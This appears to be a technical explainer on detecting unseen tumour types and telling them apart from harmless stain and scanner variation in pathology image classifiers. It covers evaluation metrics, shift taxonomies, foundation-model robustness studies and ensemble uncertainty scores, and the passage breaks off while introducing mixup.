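# Detecting unseen tissue types and staining variation in computational pathology

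## Whole-slide images, pathology classifiers and unseen tissue

Computational pathology uses software to analyze digitized images of tissue, mostly to help pathologists detect, classify and grade cancer. The software works on whole-slide images, which are scans of entire glass slides and often contain billions of pixels each. In their survey *Computational pathology*, Hosseini, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2024) describe April 2017 as a turning point, when the US Food and Drug Administration approved a Philips slide scanner for limited diagnostic use. Hospitals have adopted the technology slowly since then, and pathologists have validated very few of the field's models in clinical practice.

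To build most diagnostic classifiers in computational pathology, developers fix a list of diagnoses, train a neural network on slides with those labels, and use it to assign one of the labels to each new slide. Pathologists regularly see tissue that these lists don't include. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognize such tissue by scoring how far each input departs from the training data and flagging inputs past some threshold. This is harder because slides also depart from the training data for reasons unrelated to disease, such as a different batch of stain or a different scanner.

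### From lymph node to image

In breast cancer, surgeons remove the sentinel lymph nodes from the armpit, the first nodes that drain the tumor, to check whether the cancer has begun to spread. Laboratory staff preserve the tissue in formalin (fixation), then examine it by eye and choose which parts to sample (grossing). They cut thin slices with a microtome, stain them and cover them with glass. The routine stain, hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), colors cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink.

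A scanner then digitizes the slide. Much of the research on this task uses the CAMELYON collection, which Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) described in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*. Its first release, CAMELYON16, contains 399 slides from two Dutch hospitals, each with its own scanner. One scanner recorded pixels 0.24 micrometers wide and the other 0.23, according to *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*, which used the collection as an outside test. At 0.24 micrometers, one square centimeter of tissue fills about 1.7 billion pixels.

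That is far too much for an ordinary image network to process at once, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small squares called patches. *NRK-ABMIL*, a paper on finding small metastases, used a color threshold to locate the tissue and cut it into patches of 224 by 224 pixels. At full scanner resolution, a square centimeter of tissue would give nearly 35,000 patches of this size.

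A patch classifier assigns a score to each square patch of a slide. In *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) trained and validated ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on 270 CAMELYON16 slides, using equal numbers of tumor and healthy patches. The network gives each patch a tumor score between 0 and 1.

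### The closed list of labels

CAMELYON16 has 399 slides, 159 with metastases and 240 without, according to *A generalized deep learning framework for whole-slide image segmentation and analysis*. The later CAMELYON17 release divides the metastases by size. Neither dataset has a label for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune cells that fill lymph nodes. Such short label lists are normal in pathology. Hosseini and colleagues contrast the four classes of CAMELYON17 with the 20,000 categories in one version of ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs.

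The mathematics of the output layer then forces a choice. For each label *k* on its list, the network computes a number called a logit, *z*, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax divides by a sum over only the listed labels, so their probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a patch has a logit of 2.0 for "tumor" and 0.5 for "normal". The probability of "tumor" is 0.82. A patch of lymphoma that fits neither label well might have logits of −3.0 and −4.5, but its probability of "tumor" is also 0.82, because only the difference between the logits matters. Softmax discards their overall level, which is partly why some detectors work on the logits directly.

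A probability close to 0.5 isn't enough to identify unseen tissue either, because the classifier can give that score to a patch of lymphoma or to a blurred or borderline patch of ordinary breast metastasis.

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology Using Multi-Head Convolutional Neural Networks*, Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020) trained networks to distinguish normal lymph node from breast cancer metastasis. They then tested whether the networks' predictions were more uncertain on nodes containing lymphoma, which belongs to neither class. In their conference slides, they said the aim was to "fail loudly".

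*Cross-Domain Generalization of a CNN* (2026) used 20,000 lymph-node patches to test a network trained on cancers of the mouth and throat. The network labeled only 3,924 of the 11,775 normal patches as normal and the other two-thirds as cancer. The patches were also smaller than the training images and came from a different production process, so the result can't separate the effect of the new organ from the effect of the new images.

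### Wrong labels and missing findings

A breast-metastasis detector that labels lymphoma "tumor" is wrong, even though lymphoma is a tumor, because the label means that breast cancer has spread to the lymph node. Surgeons and oncologists act on that meaning.

Kim (2024), in *Incidental discovery of invasive lobular carcinoma and anaplastic large cell lymphoma*, reports a case in which people made the same mistake without a classifier. During breast surgery on a 55-year-old woman, a rapid examination of frozen tissue from two sentinel nodes "confirmed metastasis", and the surgeon removed more nodes from the armpit. The final examination found no breast cancer in any of the 15 nodes. The large abnormal cells in the sentinel nodes were a rare lymphoma. (The report is somewhat inconsistent about the frozen-tissue examination, since another passage describes the pathologist as unable to tell the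 two diseases apart and deferring the decision.) Additional stains for particular proteins settled the diagnosis, and a classifier of H&E images never receives those. A detector would only have needed to withhold the label and send the slide to someone who could order those stains, without naming the lymphoma itself.

A metastasis detector could leave other lymphomas unreported. *Follicular lymphoma without lymphadenopathy incidentally diagnosed by sentinel lymph node biopsy* (Hiraoka, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022) describes a 73-year-old woman whose sentinel node was correctly found to be free of breast metastasis in a rapid examination during surgery. Later examination of the node found follicular lymphoma, and her doctors referred her to a hematologist. A metastasis detector that labelled this node "normal" would have been correct about metastasis but would have missed the lymphoma.

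The same can happen when a classifier's answer is "tumor". *Synchronous lymph node involvement by metastatic carcinoma and lymphoma* (Bigham, Rawas and colleagues, 2022) describes a 74-year-old woman who had both diseases in a single node. A classifier could locate the carcinoma perfectly and still miss the lymphoma.

These cases are rare. Hiraoka and colleagues counted only three earlier publications reporting lymphoma discovered through a sentinel-node biopsy for breast cancer. But omissions are hard to see in the usual test results, because a benchmark that tests only for metastases would mark the classifier's answer as correct in both of the last two cases. Software that looks for probable classification errors would find none in these cases. Pathologists guard against such omissions by habitually checking the rest of the tissue for secondary diagnoses after making the main one, as Hosseini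 and colleagues describe.

### Representations and slide-level labels

Before the final layer computes its logits, a network converts the patch into a long list of numbers called its representation. Patches with similar tissue tend to have similar representations, so we can measure how far a new patch lies from the training patches.

Researchers used to train a network for each task, but many now start from a pathology foundation model, a large, reusable network pretrained on many pathology images. Much of this pretraining needs no diagnostic labels. Some models are also trained to match images with the reports that describe them. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two such models: CONCH, which represents a patch as 512 numbers, and TITAN, which represents an entire slide as 768.

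Hospital archives usually record a diagnosis for the slide or the patient and not for each patch. Multiple-instance learning is a way of training on such labels. The network combines the patch representations into one representation of the slide, predicts the slide's label from it, and adjusts itself according to the error. In the common attention-based version the combination is a weighted average,

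$$h = \sum_p a_p u_p$$

where *u* is the representation of patch *p* and *a* is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and training sets them along with everything else. A tiny metastasis can therefore dominate the result if its patches receive large weights. The weights come from the original task, though, and nothing in that training ensures that a patch of lymphoma will receive a large one.

### A score and a threshold

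An OOD detector computes a score *s*(*x*) for each image *x* and compares it with a threshold *τ*. If a higher score means a more novel image, the detector flags the image when *s*(*x*) is greater than *τ*. (Kahya and colleagues use a score that is higher for familiar images, so they flag images that score below the threshold.) Developers generally build the detector only from in-distribution cases, those with the tissue types and diagnoses in the training data, because nobody can collect examples of everything else.

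Two measures of performance appear throughout the literature, and ten invented slides are enough to work through both.

| Slides | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Six in-distribution nodes (normal or with breast metastasis) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.70 |
| Four nodes with lymphoma | 0.18, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random unseen-tissue case scores as more novel than a random in-distribution case. Four lymphomas and six in-distribution nodes form 24 pairs. The lymphomas at 0.80 and 0.90 each score higher than all six nodes, the one at 0.55 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.18 scores higher than two. The lymphoma therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

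FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unseen-tissue cases that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to keep at least 95% of in-distribution cases. Lower values are better. Keeping five of the six nodes would be only 83%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.70 to keep all six. The detector then also accepts the lymphomas at 0.18 and 0.55, which makes the FPR95 50%.

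Some papers instead set the threshold to catch 95% of the unseen tissue and report the share of in-distribution cases wrongly flagged. That share is 67% on the same ten slides, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before comparing their figures.

A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still perform poorly. Kahya and colleagues trained a classifier on two common types of lung cancer and tested 40 existing detectors on other tumors. The simplest detector flags an input as novel when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low. On one set of breast-cancer slides, its AUROC was 0.78, almost the same as in the invented example, but its FPR95 was 82%. This means that a threshold that accepted 95% of the lung cancers would also have accepted about four in five breast cancers as lung cancer.

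Researchers also use AUROC to evaluate ordinary classifiers, which can cause confusion. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.975 for their metastasis network on CAMELYON16. This measures how well the network ranks tumor patches above healthy ones and provides no evidence about how it handles lymphoma.

Results depend heavily on which unseen tissue the testers choose. Far OOD tissue plainly differs from the training classes, while near OOD tissue closely resembles them. For their lung classifier, Kahya and colleagues counted brain, skin and uterine tumors as far, and gland-forming cancers of the breast, colon and pancreas as near. This division is a judgment about biology and does not always predict how hard the tissue is to detect. Using whole-slide representations, their own detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on colon cancer, a near case, and 0.94 on uterine cancer, a far one.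 Both sets of slides came from the same research consortium.

### New tumor or new scanner

Kahya and colleagues also include a "very far" group of slides, which have a different kind of stain that marks specific proteins. Their detector separated these from H&E slides almost perfectly. Flagging them is reasonable because the lung classifier was trained only on H&E. But the group is "very far" because of its stain, and a detector that reacts to milder differences between two laboratories' H&E slides would frequently flag tissue that is well represented in the classifier's training data.

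Such differences affect the representations. In *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology*, Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues (2023) show the same tissue slides scanned on two scanners. The two sets of images differ visibly in color and occupy different positions in feature space.

In the ten-slide example, suppose that the in-distribution node scoring 0.70 came from a new laboratory and would have scored 0.40 with the original stain and scanner. With that lower score, the AUROC would rise only from 0.79 to 0.83, but the FPR95 would fall from 50% to 25%. At 0.70, this one harmless slide raises the threshold enough that the detector misses a second lymphoma. Keeping the threshold at 0.40 would catch that lymphoma but also flag the harmless slide.

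A detector reduces each image to a single score, which both a new tumor and a new scanner can raise. *SOoD*, a paper on colorectal tissue, argues that a practical detector must handle both kinds of change at once. The main candidates are scores based on deep ensembles and on feature distance. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement can be a sign of novelty. Feature-distance scores measure how far an image's representation lies from those of the training images. The central question is whether either score rises more for clinically new tissue than for harmless variation in stain and scanner, by enough for a threshold to separate the two.

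## Deciding which changes in a slide should raise an alarm

Before choosing a novelty score, developers need to decide which changes in a slide a detector should flag. For each kind of change, they can ask whether the diagnosis is different and whether the classifier still works. For some slides, a rescan is also more useful than a pathologist's review.

| Change | Does the diagnosis change? | Does the classifier still work? | Response |
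|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor type missing from the labels | Yes | No, because none of its labels is right | Flag |
| Familiar tumor type from another organ | The site changes, and often the treatment | Often for the cell type, never for the site | Flag if the label implies a site |
| Ordinary tissue from a neighboring organ | Usually not | Sometimes | Disputed |
| Immunohistochemistry instead of H&E | No | Unknown unless someone has tested it | Flag as the wrong input and find the H&E slide |
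| Different H&E staining | No | Usually, with some loss of accuracy | Pass, unless the answer is probably wrong |
| Different scanner | No | Depends on the model | Pass, unless the answer is probably wrong |
| Blur from poor focus | No | Often not | Rescan |
| Folds and pen marks | No, but they can hide tissue | Not reliably in the affected area | Exclude the area, or cut a new section |

### Cases that are hard to sort

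Whether a tumor type is unseen depends on the label list. Lymphoma is unseen tissue for a breast-metastasis detector, but it is one of the 14 labels in the soft-tissue tumor classifier that Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*. In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) note that many breast datasets omit borderline lesions and rarer carcinomas because these are uncommon or hard to annotate.

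A familiar tumor type from another organ is a harder case. *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* describes models that distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma (which forms glands) and squamous cell carcinoma (which resembles the flat cells of skin). The researchers estimated uncertainty with dropout, repeating each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measuring how much the outputs varied. They used the training data to set an uncertainty cutoff and kept only the predictions below it. These predictions were still accurate for adenocarcinomas and squamous cell carcinomas from organs other than the lung.

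That result looks like successful generalization. Yet Kahya and colleagues wanted their lung-cancer detector to flag gland-forming cancers of other organs. Both choices are reasonable because "adenocarcinoma" can have different meanings. If it only means that the tumor forms glands, the label can be correct for a colon cancer. If it means that the cancer began in the lung, the label is wrong for a colon cancer that has spread there, which an oncologist would treat differently from a lung cancer. Jahanifar and colleagues even list tissue from other cancers and other species as possible causes of covariate shift, a change in appearance that keeps the labels the same.

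Pathologists often order immunohistochemistry, which stains specific proteins, for tissue they have already seen in H&E, so the disease is the same and only the image is unsuitable for the classifier. Oh and colleagues regard tests with other stains as too easy because the images are so far from the training data. Detecting these slides still prevents mix-ups, but it is weak evidence that the detector would recognize a new tumor.

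*Unleashing the potential of AI for pathology* recommends that software distinguish noisy images, such as those with pen marks, from OOD images, and notes that researchers have done little work on models that decline to answer for either reason. Oh and colleagues simulated blur, color changes, digitization faults and other artifacts on two public collections of H&E patches. The accuracy of one ResNet-50, a mid-sized standard network pretrained on pathology images, fell from 97% to 57% on breast tumors and from 96% to 82% on colorectal tissue. Rescanning can correct poor focus, but it can't remove a fold in the tissue itself.

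Some changes don't fit into the table, including two that Jahanifar and colleagues describe. *Prior shift* is a change in how common each diagnosis is. For example, developers might train a detector on regions full of dividing cells and then run it on whole slides of normal tissue, where dividing cells are rare. In *posterior shift*, the same image gets a different label, perhaps because two pathologists grade it differently. A novelty score for one slide would miss both shifts, since each image can look exactly like the training data.

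Their remaining category, *class-conditional shift*, is harder for a detector to handle. The labels stay the same but one class looks different, as when a classifier trained on early-stage cancers is applied to late-stage ones. A high novelty score here would reflect a real biological difference rather than a new laboratory or a class missing from the label set.

### Flagging new classes and flagging mistakes

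Oh and colleagues propose a rule based on whether the correct label is among those the classifier can assign. Under a semantic shift it is not, so the classifier can only be wrong, and they argue that the detector should always flag the image. Under a covariate shift the correct label is available, and they want the detector to flag only the images the classifier gets wrong.

Their reason is that flagging everything unfamiliar would conflict with generalization, since developers work to build classifiers that remain accurate at new hospitals. If a detector flagged every slide from a new hospital, it would withhold correct answers along with wrong ones, and improving the classifier would not make it more useful there.

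A detector can't apply the second half of this rule literally, because nobody knows which of the classifier's answers are wrong when a slide arrives. It can only rank the answers by how likely they are to be wrong, so the rule is mainly useful as a standard for testing. To test for unseen classes, Oh and colleagues left some classes out of training and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated images of those classes from in-distribution images. To test for mistakes, they used altered images of the trained classes and measured how well each score separated the classifier's errors from its correct answers.

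They object to using AUROC for this second test because it is sensitive to the classifier's accuracy. Two networks could differ in AUROC because of their classifiers as well as their novelty scores. They instead use the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), which compares a detector's ranking with a random order and a perfect one.

Suppose a classifier reads ten slides from a new laboratory and gets two wrong. A pathologist then rereads them one by one, starting with the slide that has the highest score, and corrects any errors. We can plot the number of uncorrected errors against the number of slides reread and measure the area *A* under the line. A perfect ranking puts both errors first, which gives an area of 2. A random order gives 10 on average. If the detector ranks the errors first and fourth, its area is 4:

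$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{detector}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{10 - 4}{10 - 2} = 75\%$$

A score can do well on one test and poorly on the other, and in their experiments different scores tended to do best on each. So a detector that follows the whole rule may need two scores, one for missing labels and another for probable mistakes.

A strict reading of the rule would let an immunohistochemistry slide through whenever the classifier happened to be right, because the staining doesn't change the disease. That is hard to defend if nobody has tested the classifier on such slides. The rule also leaves unclear whether "the correct label" belongs to the slide or to each patch. The woman described earlier had carcinoma and lymphoma in the same node, so "tumor" was correct for the slide, but the lymphoma patches had no correct label.

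### Colon tissue in prostate biopsies

The same ambiguity is behind a dispute about prostate biopsies. In *Predictive uncertainty estimation for out-of-distribution detection in digital pathology* (2023), Linmans, Elfwing and colleagues tested whether detectors could recognize prostate images that contained colon tissue, using colon-free biopsies as the in-distribution cases. A prostate biopsy can pick up some bowel tissue because, in one common procedure, the needle reaches the prostate through the wall of the rectum.

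Oh and colleagues call this practice misleading. A biopsy with prostate cancer and a fragment of bowel still shows prostate cancer, so the extra tissue doesn't necessarily change the label. They consider it closer to a covariate shift, which would mean flagging the biopsy only if the classifier gets it wrong. They allow an exception where the bowel tissue affects the patient's treatment or prognosis. A bowel cancer that has grown into the prostate would be a clear example. They object partly because the 2023 test doesn't separate such cases from harmless ones.

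There is also a good case for raising an alarm on unseen tissue that may be harmless. In their earlier paper on multi-head networks, Linmans and colleagues wanted a system that is accurate for the classes it has seen and gives calibrated uncertainty for "abnormalities and unseen classes". A network trained only on biopsies without colon tissue might treat colon glands as healthy prostate glands and give the right answer, but nothing in its training makes that answer dependable. The alarm is meant to get someone to look at the fragment, because it's hard to tell beforehand whether it is harmless or important.

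In practice the two positions agree on most biopsies. Under both, a biopsy should be flagged if the classifier mistakes bowel for prostate cancer or if the bowel tissue is itself cancerous. They disagree only about biopsies with harmless bowel that the classifier reads correctly. A detector loses points for not flagging these biopsies in a test that counts colon as OOD, but loses points for flagging them under the rule of Oh and colleagues.

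I would expect the wording of the labels to settle many of these cases.

 

A patch of healthy bowel fits the label "no cancer" but not "benign prostate gland", so it is a covariate shift for a classifier that uses the first label and an unseen class for one that uses the second. When the classifier grades the whole biopsy, software could flag the bowel tissue for a pathologist and still report the grade. Testers could also report harmless, misread and clinically important bowel tissue separately, which would make the results usable whether bowel is treated as a covariate shift or an unseen class.

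### The cost of a new laboratory

Oh and colleagues' rule assumes that classifiers still classify many slides from new laboratories correctly. Chai and colleagues tested this assumption with seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumor, including sarcomas (cancers of tissues such as muscle and fat) and conditions that resemble them. Six of the models were pathology foundation models, and the seventh was a ResNet-50 without pathology pretraining.

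The classifiers were trained on 835 slides stained and scanned by the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England. They were then tested on 280 more of the hospital's slides and on 813 slides from a collection stained by 74 institutions, including the same hospital. The figures below are averages of the accuracies for the 14 diagnoses.

| Model | Home hospital | Many institutions | Drop in percentage points |
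|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 88.2% | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 93.9% | 84.2% | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% | 17.4 |
| Google Path Foundation | 91.1% | 73.6% | 17.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% | 35.5 |

Chai and colleagues summarize the loss in accuracy as 6–10% for the best models, but three of the seven models lost much more. The loss also varied by diagnosis. Accuracy held up for synovial sarcoma and two other tumors, and was lowest for nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, both benign.

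The right alarm policy depends heavily on the classifier. If TITAN's overall accuracy matched its average in the table, flagging all 813 slides would withhold about 706 correct answers to stop 107 wrong ones. With the ResNet-50, it would withhold about 379 correct answers and stop 434 wrong ones. Flagging every slide would be wasteful with TITAN but fairly sensible with the ResNet-50, even though the slides are identical.

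The drop can't be attributed to staining alone, because the two test sets contain different patients and other hospitals may also have prepared the tissue differently. Chai and colleagues used the same type of scanner for both sets, so a change of scanner can't explain the drop.

In a separate experiment on scanners, they took eight cases of each diagnosis, all stained at the home hospital, and scanned every slide on three machines made by Aperio, Hamamatsu and 3D-Histech. For each model, they trained one classifier per scanner and tested all three on the same Aperio images. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and the ResNet-50 were noticeably less accurate after training on Hamamatsu or 3D-Histech images, while TITAN and UNI-v2 stayed accurate with all three scanners.

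In another experiment, they kept the tissue almost constant by cutting 30 consecutive sections from one tumor of each type. They sent one section to each of 30 hospital laboratories for staining, then scanned the returned slides on all three machines. When they plotted the colors, the images grouped mainly by scanner and much less by laboratory. UNI-v2's representations also grouped by scanner within each diagnosis, while TITAN's mostly didn't. Neither model's representations grouped visibly by laboratory.

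Chai and colleagues conclude that scanner variation was a dominant source of lost accuracy, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the overall drop. They ran no matching experiment in which only the staining changed, and they acknowledge that their color plot can't quantify how much the scanner and the staining each contributed. The plots of representations are also less reassuring about biology than they look, because each diagnosis came from a single tumor. A group that seems to represent a diagnosis could instead represent one patient's tissue.

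Adding a few outside slides to the training set helped some models considerably. The researchers added 121 slides from the multi-institution collection, an increase of about 14%. Accuracy on the other outside slides rose significantly for Google Path Foundation, UNI-v2, CONCH-v1.5 and the ResNet-50, but the changes for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM weren't statistically significant. Three of the models that improved became slightly less accurate on the home hospital's slides.

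Tests with simulated changes gave similar results for foundation models. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compares twelve of them with ResNets under eleven kinds of realistic image change. The foundation models were consistently more robust, and mid-sized ones matched or outperformed larger ones. But high accuracy on familiar slides is a poor guide to robustness. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* tests 306 classifiers that predict a genetic feature of tumors, each under four simulated staining conditions. Accuracy with the original stain was only weakly related to robustness (a correlation of −0.28).

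### Traces of the medical center in representations

A classifier can ignore differences between laboratories that are still present in its representations. This matters for novelty detection because a feature-distance score usually depends on the whole representation, including the parts the classifier doesn't use.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured these traces in ten foundation models. They collected 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five medical centers and found the 50 nearest neighbors of each patch in a model's feature space. Their robustness index is

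$$R = \frac{\text{neighbors with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbors from the same medical center}}$$

with both counts added up over all patches. If a typical patch had 30 neighbors of its own cancer type and 40 from its own center, the index would be 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

A simple linear classifier could identify the medical center from the representations with 93–99% accuracy. For Phikon-v2, it identified the center with 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Part of that gap may arise because some patches don't contain enough information to identify the cancer, as the researchers point out.

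When a nearest-neighbor classifier mislabeled a patch, de Jong and colleagues checked which center the neighbors with the wrong label came from. They included only breast and colon cancers, which had patches from all five centers, so about a fifth of these neighbors would come from the patch's own center by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, which means the classifier was matching these patches by hospital instead of by disease.

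De Jong and colleagues doubt that developers can cleanly remove these differences once a model represents them. Hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the features that identify a hospital probably overlap with features that describe disease. This doubt counts against the view that a good general-purpose model should represent the differences, because they are real features of the images, and that developers can remove them later.

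Kömen and colleagues developed the idea into PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centers. Its robustness index keeps only the neighbors that set biology against the center:

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

*SO* counts neighbors from another center with the same biology, and *OS* counts neighbors from the same center with different biology. This index runs from 0 to 1, so its values aren't comparable with the earlier ones. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a robustness benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that Kömen and colleagues found scores from 0.463 to 0.877 across 20 models. Models with more training data tended to score higher, but none was fully robust.

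The averages hide large differences between datasets. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues report that Phikon-v2 scored 0.77 on the benchmark's esophageal cancer images but only 0.02 on its CAMELYON patches. When they automatically grouped the CAMELYON representations, the groups partly matched the five medical centers and had no relation to whether a patch contained metastasis. Patches from the three centers that used the same scanner model formed one cloud, while those from the two centers with other scanners formed their own. This fits the scanner effect in the sarcoma study, although those two centers also differed in staining. Further training can reduce the problem. Filiot and colleagues raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87, and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness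 and downstream performance* (2026) reports values approaching 0.9.

An average index also leaves out many patches. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found that only 10–46% of the CAMELYON patches contributed to the index, depending on the model. The rest had neither the same tissue from another center (*SO*) nor different tissue from the same center (*OS*) among their nearest neighbors. The researchers therefore searched further out for each patch's five nearest *SO* and five nearest *OS* patches, and compared the average distances. The resulting margin is positive if the *SO* patches are closer on average.

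On 20,400 CAMELYON patches, the representations of 20 pathology models could be used to identify the medical center with 91–100% balanced accuracy and to distinguish tumor from normal tissue with 93–99%. Both kinds of information were therefore present in every model, but the models differed in which had more influence on distance. The median margin was positive for 13 models and negative for seven. The share of patches without a positive margin was 9% for GenBio-PathFM, 13% for Virchow2, 65% for UNI and 99% for Hibou-L. Most models did better on the other two datasets, but the worst tenth of patches still had a negative average margin in every model.

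Classifier accuracy is a poor guide to the distances between a model's representations. Using Hibou-L's representations, a classifier separated tumor from normal tissue with 97% balanced accuracy, about the same as with CONCH's. Yet for almost every patch, changing the medical center affected distance more than changing between normal tissue and metastasis. A distance score built on such a model could flag a new hospital's slides even where a classifier would read them correctly. However, these comparisons cover only familiar tissues, so they don't show how far a lymphoma would lie from either normal tissue or metastasis.

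## Scoring novelty by disagreement within an ensemble

Ensemble scores are based on the networks' predictions, not on distances between representations. The training labels specify the correct class for familiar tissue, so every network in the ensemble should learn to predict it. The training data has no labels for lymphoma or any other missing class, so the networks may disagree about it. A new stain should cause less disagreement, provided each network has learned to ignore color differences that don't affect the diagnosis.

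### One prediction or several

The simplest score needs only one network. It takes the classifier's highest softmax probability and subtracts it from 1:

$$s(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$$

A patch with a tumor probability of 0.82 gets a novelty score of 0.18. With two classes, the score can't go above 0.5.

Ensemble disagreement is still a standard baseline, but modern representations haven't made it reliable. Kahya and colleagues applied it to their lung-cancer classifier, using whole-slide representations from TITAN. On five H&E collections of brain, breast, colon and pancreatic cancers, AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.81, and FPR95 was between 79% and 85%. With another classifier they trained, which combined CONCH's patch representations by attention, AUROC on the same collections was only 0.48 to 0.70. At the threshold that kept 95% of lung cancers, the detector also accepted all 434 immunohistochemistry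 slides, which look plainly different from H&E.

The other methods collect *M* predictions for each patch and average them:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

Monte Carlo dropout gets multiple predictions from a single network by switching off random units on each pass. Developers normally use dropout only during training, to keep the network from depending too heavily on any one unit. Here they leave it on after training and run the same patch through the network repeatedly, often 50 times.

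A deep ensemble usually has five members, each trained from different random starting weights. Because each member is a full network, both training and using the ensemble take several times the compute of a single network.

Linmans, van der Laak and Litjens (2020), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology*, proposed multi-head networks for this task because they need less computation than an ensemble of separate networks. A multi-head network has one shared body and several output layers, called heads, that each make their own prediction. The whole model trains at once and needs only one pass per patch. During training, the loss function distributes the corrections among the heads to encourage them to specialize.

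### Entropy and mutual information

Once there are several predictions, the usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy of their average:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For two classes, it ranges from 0, when the average assigns probability 1 to one class, to ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when it assigns 0.5 to each.

High entropy can have two causes. Each network may be unsure, or each may be sure of a different answer. Mutual information isolates the disagreement by subtracting the networks' average individual entropy from the total:

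$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right)$$

Researchers often call the subtracted term *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning ambiguity in the image, and the remainder *epistemic* uncertainty, meaning gaps in what the model has learned.

Three invented patches, each read by five networks, show the difference.

| Tumor probabilities from the five networks | Average | Total entropy | Average individual entropy | Mutual information |
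|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| 0.58 from all five | 0.58 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0 |
| 0.98 from all five | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

The first two patches have the same average prediction and therefore the same total entropy. Mutual information is higher for the first because the networks' predictions differ, while on the second they all give the same uncertain prediction. A blurred patch of ordinary metastasis might produce the second pattern.

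Suppose the third patch comes from an unseen tumor. Its entropy is low and its mutual information is zero, so neither score flags it. No other formula applied to these five outputs would help, since an ordinary breast metastasis could produce the same numbers. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, prove that, in general, mutual information is zero if and only if all members give the same probabilities. It therefore measures agreement between members, which can agree even on tissue they never saw in training.

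With two classes, entropy and the highest averaged probability also rank patches identically, because both depend only on how far the average is from 0.5. Both scores reflect disagreement indirectly, through its effect on the average, and several of the older pathology results use such scores.

### Why separately trained networks agree

The networks in a typical ensemble, such as the one Pocevičiūtė and colleagues built, are trained separately but on the same labeled slides. They also have the same architecture and differ only in their random seed.

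Suppose large, irregular nuclei reliably distinguish breast metastasis from normal lymph node. Each ensemble member can learn this cue independently. A squamous cell carcinoma from the throat may have similar nuclei, so all five members can label it "tumor" with high probability. Standard ensemble training penalizes mistakes on the training patches but does not encourage members to disagree on other inputs.

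A classifier can be more confident about unseen tissue than about familiar tissue. Softmax is least certain about patches that fall between the known classes, so a new type of tumor that lies far from the boundary on the "tumor" side can look like an especially clear example of that class. For example, a tumor that shows the learned cue in an exaggerated form might have a logit of 6 for "tumor" and −1 for "normal", which gives a tumor probability of 0.999.

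Ensemble members can also disagree about familiar tissue, such as a patch at the edge of a small metastasis. An ensemble detector is useful only if its members disagree more often about new tissue than about difficult familiar tissue.

### Squamous carcinoma in lymph nodes

Thagaard, Hauberg and colleagues (2020) ran the clearest early test of this in *Can you trust predictive uncertainty under real dataset shifts in digital pathology?* They trained networks to find breast adenocarcinoma in lymph nodes, using 372 slides from six hospitals. The unseen tissue was head and neck squamous cell carcinoma that had also spread to lymph nodes.

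All the networks were ResNet-50s. The researchers compared a single network with Monte Carlo dropout, a five-member ensemble and *mixup*, which changes the training images instead of collecting more predictions. Mixup blends two random training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

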